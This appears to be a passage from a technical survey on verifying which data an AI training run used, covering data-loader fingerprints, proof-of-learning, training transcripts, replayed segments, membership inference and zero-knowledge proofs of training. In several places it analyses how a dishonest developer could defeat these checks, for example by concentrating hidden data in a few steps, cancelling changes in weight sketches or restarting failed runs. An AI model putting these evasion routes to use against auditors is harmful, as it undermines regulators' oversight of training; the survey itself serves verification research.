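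Some ways of combining hashes can miss a substitution, so the choice matters. One of the four constructions from Clarke and colleagues uses XOR, which makes two copies of the same value cancel out. It also counts records, so adding two copies of a document changes the count. But if a run reads its corpus twice, somebody could replace both readings of an approved document with two readings of a hazardous one without changing the XOR or the count. Multiplication and ordinary addition don't have this weakness.

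Chantasantitam and colleagues combine each record with its index (its position in the dataset). Otherwise, a compromised disk could return record 12 when the loader requested record 7, and vice versa, without changing the fingerprint. But the index doesn't show that the loader requested records in the order the seed dictates, because any order produces the same fingerprint. To make the order checkable, the loader could hash the step number with each record, but someone would then have to process the whole corpus to compute the expected fingerprint for that seed.

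The fingerprint comparison also differs slightly from the membership claim, because it succeeds only if the run read the entire corpus a known number of times. A run that stopped after 60% of the corpus would satisfy the membership claim but fail the comparison. Because the comparison comes at the end, a mismatch doesn't show which record was wrong, and the model has already trained on it. That may be good enough for a regulator, who can refuse the certificate.

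Chantasantitam and colleagues needed 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record to multiply the large numbers in the fingerprint. In their GPT-2 run, where each record needed 43 milliseconds of training, the total time rose from 401 to 425 minutes. The proportional increase is larger for faster operations. Computing statistics over the same collection of novels took 577 minutes with the fingerprint and 332 without. At 2.44 milliseconds per block, fingerprinting the billion-document corpus would take one processor core about 30 days, although many cores could share the work. A regulator's signature would probably cover a Merkle root rather than a multiset hash, so someone also has to show that both were computed from the same dataset. The team uses a signed statement to do this.

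Clarke and colleagues also used multiset hashes to check that storage returns what was last written to it. This matters for loaders because they often write temporary files, such as tokenised blocks, and read them back later, and no approved root covers those files. In the scheme, a small trusted checker adds every write to one multiset hash and every read to another, along with the address and a time stamp. At the end it reads everything back once. If the two hashes agree, the storage always returned what the loader had last written there. The checker needs only two hashes and a counter, however large the storage is.

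### Hashing on the GPU

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the check onto the GPU, so fewer steps come after it. It hashes each record once it is in GPU memory and adds the result to a running sum, using the same kind of additive hash as Facebook's. After the last batch, it compares the sum with one that the dataset's provider signed. This works even when data travels from storage to the GPU without passing through the main processor. It also covers decompression, because the provider hashes the uncompressed data and a faulty decompressor would produce a mismatch.

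Gan and Ghodsi report that GPUs authenticate datasets up to 180 times faster, and models up to 269 times faster, than a baseline on an ordinary processor. The whole data pipeline ran up to 27 times faster on a set of images and up to 10 times faster on a set of short texts. With small batches of the texts, authentication took 76% of the pipeline's time in the baseline and 5% in Sentry. The largest speedups somewhat overstate the method's advantage. The 269-fold figure is for SHA-3, and the gain was between 1.1 and 30 times for SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions to speed up. The datasets were also tiny. The 50,000 images come to about 150 megabytes, so the billion-document corpus is some 28,000 times larger.

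At 64 bytes, Sentry's fingerprint looks too short for an adversarial setting. Facebook's is 2 kilobytes. Sums are easier to attack than ordinary hashes, because someone who can vary many documents at once can search for changes that cancel out. If an attacker could vary a few million documents, the generalised birthday attack would take very roughly 2⁴⁵ operations against a 64-byte sum, which is easily feasible. A longer sum would fix this but would be somewhat slower.

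Gan and Ghodsi also assume that whoever runs the software is honest. They want to protect users from datasets altered in transit or in storage, and they suggest secure hardware on the GPU to relax this assumption. A regulator would need that hardware, because the developer runs the software and might not be honest. With the hardware and a root over token blocks, the verifier could stop trusting most of the loader, because each block's hash would be checked when it reached the GPU. The verifier would still have to trust the hashing code, the GPU, and the earlier proof that the blocks came from approved documents.

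### Inputs that never pass through the loader

Even a perfect loader controls only the data that passes through it, and a training run has other inputs. The largest is usually the starting weights. At two bytes per weight, the 405-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes, roughly a fifth of the size of the billion-document corpus. The commitment that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose includes the starting weights, but a hash can't rule out earlier training on forbidden papers. To show that the weights had no earlier training, the developer can generate them from a short committed seed with a public program that anyone can rerun. If the run starts from an existing model, the developer needs a certificate for that model's training too, and so on back to a random start.

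Text can also be stored in the code. A laboratory protocol of a few pages takes up perhaps 15 kilobytes, and a modern training system contains hundreds of megabytes of software. Developers have legitimate reasons to put text there, such as the standard instructions that some training programs insert before every conversation. A hash of the code commits the developer to this text along with everything else in the code, but an auditor still has to find it. It helps if the specification requires every token in a batch to come from either a document in the corpus or a short public list of separators.

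Synthetic text is text that another model writes for use in training. A developer who saves it before training starts can hash it, filter it and include it in the corpus like any other text. But an authority can infer less about its content from its source than it could for a textbook, where the publisher's catalogue gives some idea of what the book contains. A model trained on hazardous papers can restate them in new words, and a search for exact copies would not find the result. The authority would have to examine the text itself or ask how the model that wrote it was trained.

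### When the model makes its own training data

Reinforcement learning breaks the scheme more thoroughly because the model's own outputs become part of its training data. The model attempts tasks, such as maths problems, and a reward rule scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts don't exist when the developer publishes the root, and they depend on weights that change at every step.

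In reinforcement learning, the developer can commit to the process that produces the model's attempts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who list reinforcement learning among the open problems for their cryptographic design, describe what this commitment would have to include. It would cover the random seeds and sampling settings for each attempt, so that someone with the current weights could recompute the model's output, assuming the hardware gives exactly the same answer each time. It would also cover the reference model, a frozen copy that some methods use to stop the trained model from drifting too far. If the reward is a simple rule, such as whether a program passes its tests, the rule goes into the specification, but if it comes from another trained model, that model needs a commitment for its own training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with rule-based rewards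 for maths and code, which avoid this extra commitment.

A developer should also commit to the tasks and to the code of the environment, which is the software the model interacts with while working on the tasks. If the environment lets the model search the web, outside text enters the run without passing through the loader. The developer could include that text in the commitment by having the model search a saved copy of the pages. If the model searched the live web instead, the developer would have only a log of what came back.

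An attempt is x = G(W, p, z), where W is the current weights, p is a task from the committed list, z is the seed and G is the procedure for generating text. The membership claim required x ∈ D, whereas the new claim is that G produced x from committed inputs. This holds only if W is the result of all the earlier declared steps, so one undeclared batch early in the run would undermine the evidence for everything the model wrote afterwards.

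An authority that signs a root over documents can read them first. For reinforcement learning, approving a dataset means approving a starting model, a set of tasks, an environment and a reward rule. Nobody can read the training text in advance because the model hasn't generated it yet. A model could learn something dangerous from inputs that look harmless. For example, an environment that rewards molecules for binding tightly to a human receptor might help a model learn to design toxins, even if the corpus contains no hazardous documents. The developer can save every attempt and publish a second root when the run ends, and a classifier can then score the attempts like any other text, but only after the model has learned from them.

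## Can a verifier check the run by repeating parts of it?

Even if a verified loader delivers only approved blocks, the verifier still has to check whether the training program used them. Berghoff proposed repeating the whole run and comparing the final weights. But Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this for every run would have to spend as much on computing as all the AI developers combined. It is cheaper for the verifier to repeat only a few of the stretches between checkpoints that the developer saved during training.

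### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced this approach in *Proof-of-Learning*, partly to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief may have a model's final weights but not the history of the run that produced them, so the owner can prove ownership by presenting that history. It includes the weights after every k steps, a list of the examples in each batch, a hash of each batch, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The verifier then does the following:

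1. Test whether the starting weights look like random draws from the distribution the owner claims to have used. If the run started from another model, the owner has to supply a proof for that model too.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, and pick out the largest moves in each pass over the data.
3. For each of these, check the data against its hashes, load the earlier checkpoint and repeat the k steps.
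4. Accept if the result lands within a set distance of the later checkpoint.

Honest training tends to change the model in small steps, so Jia and colleagues check the largest changes, where a fabricated record would probably show up. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that other researchers later showed that early schemes of this kind could accept false records.

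The checkpoints take up a lot of space. For a model with 405 billion weights at two bytes each, saving one every 1,000 steps during a single pass over the billion-document corpus would take about 1.8 petabytes. That figure excludes the optimizer state, the running averages that most training programs use to decide how far to move each weight. A verifier also needs this state to repeat a step.

Proof-of-learning is also designed to deter a different kind of cheat from the one a regulator is concerned about. It is meant to make forging a training history take at least as much computation as real training, which is enough to deter a thief. A developer hiding forbidden data has already trained the model and knows its true history, and might willingly do a second run if that produced a clean-looking record.

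### Training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts the idea to this harder case. It proposes a way to enforce rules on large training runs, including rules agreed between rival governments. The developer keeps a training transcript consisting of the settings, the ordered batches of data and the checkpoints. Once the verifier confirms that the transcript is genuine, it can examine the data for violations.

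Shavit calls a protocol J-efficient if verification takes at most J time, and F-hard if nobody can produce an acceptable false transcript in less than F time. Ideally, J is a small fraction of the training time and F is many times the training time. Shavit had no protocol that provably achieved this, but suggested several measures that would help. The developer could commit to its settings and data before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights a false transcript would have to explain. Verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. To protect trade secrets, the developer could hand over only hashes at first, and the two sides could later run the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both trust.

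### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues, who include Shavit, narrowed the problem to the data. In their definition, a prover trains on a dataset D\* and gets final weights W\*. It then gives the verifier a transcript T = {D, M, W}, which contains the dataset it claims to have used (D), the settings (M) and the checkpoints (W). Apart from the small failure rates mentioned earlier, the verifier must accept the true transcript and reject any in which D differs from D\*, even if the prover uses more computation on the forgery than it used on training.

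To achieve this, a protocol needs two properties. Faithfulness means the verifier can detect checkpoints that did not come from training on D. Uniqueness means the prover can't find a second dataset that really would lead to W\*.

The main test of faithfulness is to repeat a segment, meaning the training between two checkpoints. Suppose the segment runs from Wᵢ₋₁ to Wᵢ, and the verifier's repetition ends at Ŵᵢ. The reproduction error is

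‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖),

where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. In words, it is the gap between the two end points as a fraction of the average distance travelled. The segment passes if this is below a tolerance ε in nearly all repetitions.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, which start at (0, 0) and end at (3, 4) according to the transcript. If the verifier's repetition ends at (3, 4.1), the gap is 0.1 and the average distance travelled is about 5.04, so the error is 2%. If it ends at (4, 3), the error is 28%. With a tolerance ε of 5%, the first result passes and the second fails. The verifier can choose ε by repeating an honest segment several times and seeing how much the results vary.

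### A seed computed from the dataset

Repeating segments can't show that only one dataset could have produced the final weights, W\*. A developer who already has W\* might look for a harmless dataset that also leads to it. If it found one, every segment of the resulting transcript would repeat correctly. The developer could pick "random" starting weights that are already close to W\*. Or, knowing the current weights at each step, it could write or reorder examples so that training on them pushed the weights towards W\*.

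Choi and colleagues prevent this by computing the random seed from the hashes of the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

Here ∘ means joining strings end to end. The developer chooses s_rand, a 32-bit number, so that it can run more than one experiment on the same data. Public pseudorandom generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The verifier can recompute s from the hashes alone, then check that the transcript uses the starting weights and order that s produces.

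To design an example that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, the developer has to know what the weights will be when training reaches that example. But those weights depend on the seed, which depends on every example in the dataset, including the one being designed. Changing one character of one document produces new starting weights and a new order of examples, so the developer's earlier calculations no longer apply. The developer can only guess, and each guess takes a training run to test.

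The guesses are also very unlikely to succeed, because large neural networks have many equivalent solutions. Rearranging the internal units of a layer changes the list of weights but not the model's behaviour, and a layer of 1,000 units has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ arrangements. A run from a fresh random start should therefore end up far from W\*. This argument is informal, and it fails for simple linear models, where every starting point leads to roughly the same weights. It also assumes that nobody can write examples that push the weights in a chosen direction regardless of the current weights. Choi and colleagues knew of no way to do this.

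They suggest that computing the seed with a Merkle tree may be best, so that the developer has to reveal only the data a check requires. In that case, the approved root r could go directly into the seed, which would tie the starting weights to the authority's signature.

The seed doesn't stop a developer from training on the approved data in the right order and secretly adding extra batches. That developer isn't replacing one dataset with another, and the declared part of its transcript is true.

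### Testing for data that was not used

Repeating a segment takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues first look for evidence that takes less. Their test uses the brief overfitting described earlier, in which a model does unusually well on text it has just seen. The memorisation of document d by weights W is the average loss (prediction error) on held-out text minus the loss on d. The test measures how much memorisation rises between the checkpoint before a segment and the checkpoint after it.

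For example, suppose the loss on held-out text is 3.30 at both checkpoints, while the loss on d falls from 3.28 to 3.20. Memorisation of d has then risen from 0.02 to 0.10. One document is weak evidence, so the verifier samples many from the segment and counts those whose memorisation rose by more than the median rise for the whole dataset. If the segment's data were no different from a random selection, about half would be counted, and the probability of counting 65 or more out of 100 would be about 0.2%.

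The main experiments used the GPT-2 run described earlier, whose training data came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The team also tested versions of Pythia with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, because the research group EleutherAI had published the exact order of their training data. The effect got clearer as models got larger, but it was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

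With a 1% sample of the data, the tests detected several kinds of false transcript. In one experiment, the team skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data it claimed to have used in a segment, and the test consistently distinguished even the 5% omission from honest training. In another, the team faked checkpoints by averaging the weights of two real ones. The fake checkpoints gave a smooth loss curve but showed no memorisation of the data that had supposedly produced them.

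Checking a 1% sample takes about 1.3% of the compute used for training. For each segment, the verifier measures the loss on four samples: the claimed data at the earlier and later checkpoints, some held-out text, and some random training data. Measuring a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%. Each segment the verifier repeats adds to that total. In the GPT-2 run, which had 18 segments, each one added 5.6% of the training compute.

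The GPT-2 experiments showed that these low-compute tests miss undeclared data, while repeating the affected segment reveals it. Unusually large weight changes can help the verifier choose which segments to repeat, but a developer could keep the changes normal by dropping as much declared data as it secretly added. The memorisation test might then detect the missing data. Because small additions can still go undetected, Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet catch copyright violations or planted backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist yet when the developer needs the seed.

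### Getting the same weights twice

A dishonest developer can exploit the tolerance ε, because a change that moves the weights by less than ε passes the check. The check needs a tolerance because computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different types of GPU add long lists of numbers in different orders, and over thousands of steps these tiny discrepancies grow into visibly different models.

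Srivastava and colleagues remove the discrepancies almost entirely by rounding. The trainer computes in higher precision than the final model needs and rounds the output of each layer, which removes the unreliable digits. This works unless a value is very close to a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 0.12349999 and another gets 0.12350001, rounding to three decimal places gives 0.123 on the first and 0.124 on the second. So the trainer logs which way it rounded these borderline values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

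They tested this by training ResNet-50, a small image classifier, and by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The trainer and auditor got identical weights on every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

If repeating the training reproduces the weights exactly, two parties can compare weights by hash, which makes disputes easy to settle. In an optimistic scheme, the trainer is presumed honest unless an auditor challenges them, and one honest auditor is enough to expose a bad run. The auditor repeats the run, and each side builds a Merkle tree over its checkpoints. If the roots differ, they compare hashes level by level, following the earliest branch that disagrees, until they find two neighbouring checkpoints where they agree on the first but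 not the second. A judge then repeats only the training between those two. With one leaf per step, a run of 2.2 million steps would need about 22 rounds of comparison.

This would take a regulator a lot of computation, because the auditor still repeats everything before the first disagreement. The rounding log also gets large at scale. For GPT-2 it came to 18 megabytes per step, far less than the 2.78 gigabytes needed to save the weights for proof-of-learning, but each step covered only 512 tokens. If the log grows in proportion to the tokens, a batch of 491,520 would need about 17 gigabytes per step, more than the weights take up. Nearly all of the logged decisions are unnecessary, so a better way of predicting which ones matter would make the log much smaller.

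*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes an alternative that uses operations designed to give bit-for-bit identical results. Its data loader puts text blocks in an order that depends only on the seed and the corpus, not on the number of machines. An auditor with a single device can therefore rebuild the batches that a cluster used at a given step. Either method could make sampled segments repeat exactly, so the verifier would no longer need ε.

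### The odds of catching a few bad steps

The developer has to commit to its checkpoints before the verifier chooses which segments to repeat. Otherwise, the developer could put the forbidden data in segments it knows won't be checked. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer publishes a Merkle root of its checkpoints after each pass over the data. A random value that did not exist before then, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, determines which segments the verifier repeats. The trainer can then delete the checkpoints that weren't selected, although a developer who makes only one pass over its data would have to commit more often for this to save any space. *OVIG* (2026) instead draws its sample after training has finished, using a seed that combines the committed model with later public randomness.

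Suppose the verifier repeats each step with probability p and always detects an invalid step when it repeats one. If the run contains k invalid steps, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Invalid steps | Chance of detection, repeating 1% | Chance of detection, repeating 10% | Share to repeat for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 37% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | 4.5% |
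| 500 | 99% | over 99.9% | 0.9% |

By this formula, the length of the run doesn't affect the chance of detection. Five hundred invalid steps are about 0.02% of a run of 2.2 million, and a 1% check would almost certainly find at least one of them. But the developer could make detection less likely by concentrating its forbidden data in a few steps. At the batch size in the GPT-2 experiment, one step holds about 490 documents of 1,000 tokens. Ten steps could hold 4,900 hazardous papers and escape a 1% check nine times out of ten. This is worrying if a small number of documents can matter, which is a question for a later section.

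The chance of catching invalid steps also depends on whether the verifier samples single steps or long segments. Suppose a run has 1,000 invalid steps, all in one 1,000-step segment. A verifier that repeats 1% of the segments has a 1% chance of checking that one. With the same amount of computing, it could repeat 1% of the steps, chosen individually, and would almost certainly catch at least one invalid step. But to start from any step, the verifier would need the weights at every step. For the 405-billion-weight model, that is about 1.8 exabytes, a thousand times more than saving them once per 1,000 steps.

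Choi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the developer reruns a chosen segment on its own cluster, saves checkpoints closer together, and lets the verifier check parts of the rerun. Auditing a small run also involves overhead. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights took 363 seconds, and that an audit repeating 34 steps took about 145 seconds, including the time to load the model and read the checkpoints.

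### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026) avoid most of the storage in *Training Witnesses* by repeating steps during training, while the weights are still in memory. They designed the system to help machine-learning researchers trust each other's results, for example by showing that a model did not train on its own test questions. A checking program runs next to the training program on the developer's machines and writes a record called the tape. For each step, it does the following:

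1. Record short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state before the step, together with hashes of the batch.
2. Let the training program run the step, then record new fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state.
3. Compute a random-looking number from these records, which nobody can predict until they are fixed. If it falls below a threshold, set to select 1% of steps in the experiments, check the step.
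4. To check a step, restore the earlier state, run the declared training procedure on the recorded batch, and compare the results.
5. Sign the record, which includes a hash of the previous record, with a key that the program uses only once.

An outside verifier reads the tape and checks the signatures, the random draws and the results of the repeated steps, without repeating any training itself. It also checks that the fingerprints after each step match those before the next, so the developer can't slip in an undeclared batch between two declared steps.

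Hashing billions of weights in full at every step would be slow, so Liu and Sharma use a sketch, which is a much shorter list of weighted sums of the weights. For example, a sketch might multiply a row of three weights, (2, 1, 3), by ⅓, ⅔ and ⅔ and add the results to get 10/3. Changing any single weight changes this number, but someone who changes two at once can cancel the effect. The row (4, 0, 3), for instance, also gives 10/3. In general, if the sketch has l numbers per row, changing a row without changing its sketch requires altering at least l + 1 of its weights. A verifier can also apply the sketch to the final weights the developer delivers and look for the result on the tape.

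The training procedure also needs checking, because a developer could hide text in the code, as the previous section described. The system extracts a self-contained, compiled version of the training step, measures its size and commits to its hash. A large hidden library would make the training step conspicuously big.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At 2.02 billion weights, on two GPUs and with 1% of steps checked, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They also inserted, removed and substituted training text at various rates. Their system detected these changes at close to the predicted rates, and with near certainty at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But the altered text was spread evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for random checks. The memorisation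 test from Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect insertions.

A verifier can use the tape to check that the run used a text or that it did not. The checking program computes a rolling hash of every window of L tokens in each batch. With L = 3, the tokens 5, 2, 7 become the number 527, and the hash is the remainder after dividing by 97, which is 42. The next window drops the 5 and adds the next token, 4, which gives 274 and a hash of 80. (A real system uses a much larger base and prime.) To check a passage, the verifier hashes it in the same way and searches the tape. A chance collision could make it look as if the run had used a passage when it had not, but it could not hide a passage that the run did use.

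An exclusion query covers one exact sequence of tokens, so the limits on proving that an exact document is absent apply here too. To establish the membership claim, a regulator would have to match everything on the tape to the approved corpus. The project's public website does a version of this by comparing the hashes on a tape with a library of known corpora and reporting how much of the text it can identify. The regulator would need that figure to be 100%, and would probably want secure hashes of whole blocks, because a developer who knows how the rolling hash works might be able to construct collisions.

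### How far to trust the tape

The scheme depends on the checking program, which the developer could try to tamper with because it runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter the program, imitate it or extract its secrets. They protect it with white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that its keys are hard to find even for someone who can inspect every instruction. The program also shares parts of its software environment with the developer's code, and they describe their protection of those parts as "best-effort". They asked an AI coding agent running Kimi K3 to produce a false tape that would pass, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a professional security audit. The assumption may be reasonable for academic researchers, but a company with a valuable model at stake could spend months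 trying to defeat the protections. Liu and Sharma's proofs allow for replacing the sealed program with a cryptographic proof of its execution, which is discussed in the next section.

Their mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the table above suggests, because the table assumes that checking an invalid step always exposes it. For each step it checks, the system compares the full optimizer state but compares the weights only through the sketch, plus one randomly chosen weight. A developer can probably avoid detection by leaving the optimizer state alone and altering a few weights so that the changes cancel out in the sketch. If the sketch had 100 numbers per row, the smallest such change would involve 101 of the 2.02 billion weights. The proof then guarantees only a one in two billion chance of catching that step.

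It isn't clear that anyone could use this gap to teach a model anything. Liu and Sharma tried to train a 100-million-weight model on malicious text while keeping the sketch unchanged, and the sketch detected every attempt they report. In a separate test, the random changes that went undetected had almost no effect on the model's output. Ordinary training on a hidden document changes a large share of the weights and usually the optimizer state. This evidence comes from experiments, though, and somebody may find a better attack.

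A developer might also restart training until a run passes the checks. Liu and Sharma say that with a 1% checking rate, an attacker would need about 100 full training runs on average to get one past the checks. This seems wrong for small amounts of cheating. A run with 100 invalid steps passes 37% of the time, so a developer who could discard failed runs would need fewer than three attempts on average. It is therefore essential that, as the protocol also requires, the verifier registers each attempt in advance and counts an abandoned run as a failure. A regulator would have to enforce this rule without punishing every developer whose hardware crashes.

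### What a finished model reveals by itself

All these methods need the developer to keep records during training. If the developer kept none, an investigator has only the finished model and can try membership inference, guessing from the model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how the first one's predictions differ between examples it was trained on and examples it wasn't. The attack worked against models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, including on hospital discharge records.

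The evidence is statistical, because a model can do well on a document it never trained on if the text is easy to predict or resembles something in the training data. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership inference tests often mistake items similar to a training example for training examples. They imagine an auditor using such a test in court, where the defendant could discredit it by showing how often it fails on similar data. They conclude that current tests can identify a group of similar items that the model has memorised, but can't reliably tell which item in the group was in the training data.

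Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To present a positive result as proof, an accuser has to show that the result would be unlikely if the model had not trained on the document. Measuring that probability would require training otherwise identical models without the document, and nobody can afford to do that for a large model.

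Zhang and colleagues argue that an author can avoid the difficulty by putting specially made "canary" text into a document before publishing it. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, hides it in an article and keeps the rest secret. A model that was not trained on the article has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning the published string a higher probability than all the others. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarked data and the extraction of training text from the model as sound evidence.

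In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) considered a similar method for a public body that would license training data to AI companies. The body would hide secret pairs of prompts and responses in the data, then check whether the finished model had learned them. They recognised that a company could still pass if it trained on its own data as well as the licensed data. To show that a company had used no other data, they turned to proof-of-learning.

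Membership inference gives a regulator little help with that question. Suppose the regulator checks a model for 10,000 hazardous papers, using a test that wrongly flags 1% of documents. The test would flag about 100 papers even if the model had seen none of them. Finding no hits wouldn't clear the model either, because it could have learned from a paper without memorising it well enough for the test to detect. And, as with the memorisation tests, the regulator can only test papers it already has.

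## Can cryptography prove the run without revealing the data?

To repeat part of a training run, a verifier needs the developer's data and weights, or a computer that both sides trust to hold them. Companies treat data and weights as trade secrets, and a government is unlikely to give a rival the weights of a military model. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could keep both secret. It would publish a file that lets anyone verify that a declared training procedure, run on the committed corpus, produced the committed model.

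A developer whose statement is true can make a file that passes the check (completeness), while one whose statement is false has only a negligible chance of doing so (soundness). The verifier learns nothing from the file that it couldn't have worked out from the public statement (zero knowledge). Most of the systems below are also succinct, so checking the file takes far less work than repeating the computation. A regulator without a computing cluster might care more about this than about the developer's privacy.

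### The statement for one training step

For step s, the public inputs are the corpus root r, the training rules, and commitments cₛ and cₛ₊₁ to the weights before and after the step. The developer proves that it knows weights Wₛ and Wₛ₊₁ and a batch B(s) that meet these conditions:

- Wₛ and Wₛ₊₁ match the commitments cₛ and cₛ₊₁.
- Every example in B(s) has a valid Merkle path to r, and the committed seed assigns it to this step.
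- Wₛ₊₁ = Wₛ − η∇L(Wₛ; B(s)).

In the last condition, L is the model's error on the batch and η is the learning rate. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the error rises as each weight increases, so subtracting a small multiple of it from the weights lowers the error. Most developers use a more elaborate rule, such as AdamW, so the proof has to cover the optimizer state too.

Each step ends at the commitment where the next one starts, so the proofs form a chain from the initial weights to the final model. The developer can merge two proofs by proving that it has checked both, and repeat this until one short proof remains.

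Proof software works with constraints, which are simple equations between numbers, so the developer has to break the update into many of them. Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 2, and predicts y by multiplying x by w. The training example is x = 3, y = 7, the error is L = ½(wx − y)², and the learning rate is 0.1. The constraints and their values are:

- p = w × x, which is 6
- e = p − y, which is −1
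- g = e × x, which is −3
- 10w′ = 10w − g, which is 23, so the new weight w′ is 2.3

Proof systems do this arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a large prime. With 97 as the prime, −3 becomes 94, and 20 − 94 = −74 becomes 23, the same answer as 20 − (−3). The developer encodes all these values in a polynomial that equals zero wherever the constraints hold. If one constraint fails, the polynomial is wrong at almost every point, so the verifier can expose the error by testing a random point. Real systems use primes of around 2²⁵⁴, which makes the chance of picking a point that misses the error negligible.

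With a complete proof of this kind, a verifier would not need to trust the data loader, the training program or the GPU. If any of them had used the wrong data, the statement would be false and the developer could not prove it. But the constraints would have to include the conversion from documents to tokens, and someone would have to check that the constraints describe the intended training procedure.

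### Matrix products, rounding and curves

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which can be checked without repeating it. A verifier can test whether C = AB by choosing a random vector v and comparing A(Bv) with Cv. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With v = (1, 2), both A(Bv) and Cv equal (63, 143). If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, Cv would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, whereas the check takes about 3n². For n = 16,384, the check takes about 5,000 times fewer.

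The shortcut fails on GPU arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain that a GPU rounds as it calculates, so A(Bv) and Cv usually differ slightly even when C is exactly what the GPU should have produced. Earlier systems avoid this by converting everything to fixed-point numbers, which are whole multiples of a small unit. This makes the arithmetic exact, but the proof is for a different computation from the one the GPU performed. To use such a proof, the developer would have to release the model that the fixed-point computation produces.

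The alternative is to prove the rounding as well, by splitting every number into its sign, exponent and fraction and checking each multiplication and addition separately. Each pair of one multiplication and one addition takes an estimated 90 constraints, so one matrix product in a 405-billion-weight model would need about 5 × 10¹³. At the million constraints per second that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, one GPU would take about 19 months to prove that product.

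Functions that curve are another expense. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn a model's scores into probabilities, and no short list of additions and multiplications computes an exponential. Most systems publish a table of permitted inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that each of its secret pairs appears there. To see how, suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 3 and the secret values are 2, 2 and 3. Then

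1/(X+2) + 1/(X+2) + 1/(X+3) = 2/(X+2) + 1/(X+3)

for every X, with the right-hand side built only from table entries and the number of times each occurs. If one of the secret values were 4, no choice of counts would make the two sides agree at more than a few values of X, so a random X exposes the error.

A single table with an entry for every input at fine precision would be enormous, so *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each input into digits. In decimal terms, e^−3.72 is e^−3 × e^−0.7 × e^−0.02, so three tables of ten entries can replace one of a thousand. Even so, softmax took 56 to 64% of the proving time for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that curved functions and number formats often account for most of the computation in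 proofs about machine learning.

### From logistic regression to image classifiers

Garg and colleagues built the first practical proofs of training in 2023. Their method covered logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input. Later systems covered neural networks. The performance figures below come from Liang and colleagues, who reran Garg's code on their own hardware and took the other figures from the original papers.

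| System | Model | Weights | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2023) | logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus 62 to commit | 30 seconds | 350 MB |
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) | VGG-11, an image classifier | 10.1 million | 15 minutes per step | 0.13 seconds | 1.6 MB |
| ZkAudit (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per step | 0.006 seconds | 9 KB |

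Another early system, Sun and Zhang's zkDL, handled image models with tens of millions of weights by treating the whole network as one flat set of constraints.

The proofs are short and quick to check, but generating them takes far too long for language models. At Kaizen's speed, which was for a model with about a twelfth as many weights as GPT-2, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment one after another would take 184 days. At that speed, proving the 2.2 million steps in one pass over the billion-document corpus would take over 60 years.

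These systems do address the membership claim, though. In Garg's formulation, the developer proves that the committed model came from running a declared algorithm on a committed dataset, which rules out other data in that run. In ZkAudit, as Allen and colleagues describe it, the developer first proves that the committed weights resulted from training on the committed data, and auditors can later request proofs about any function of either.

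### Which of the larger systems exclude undeclared data?

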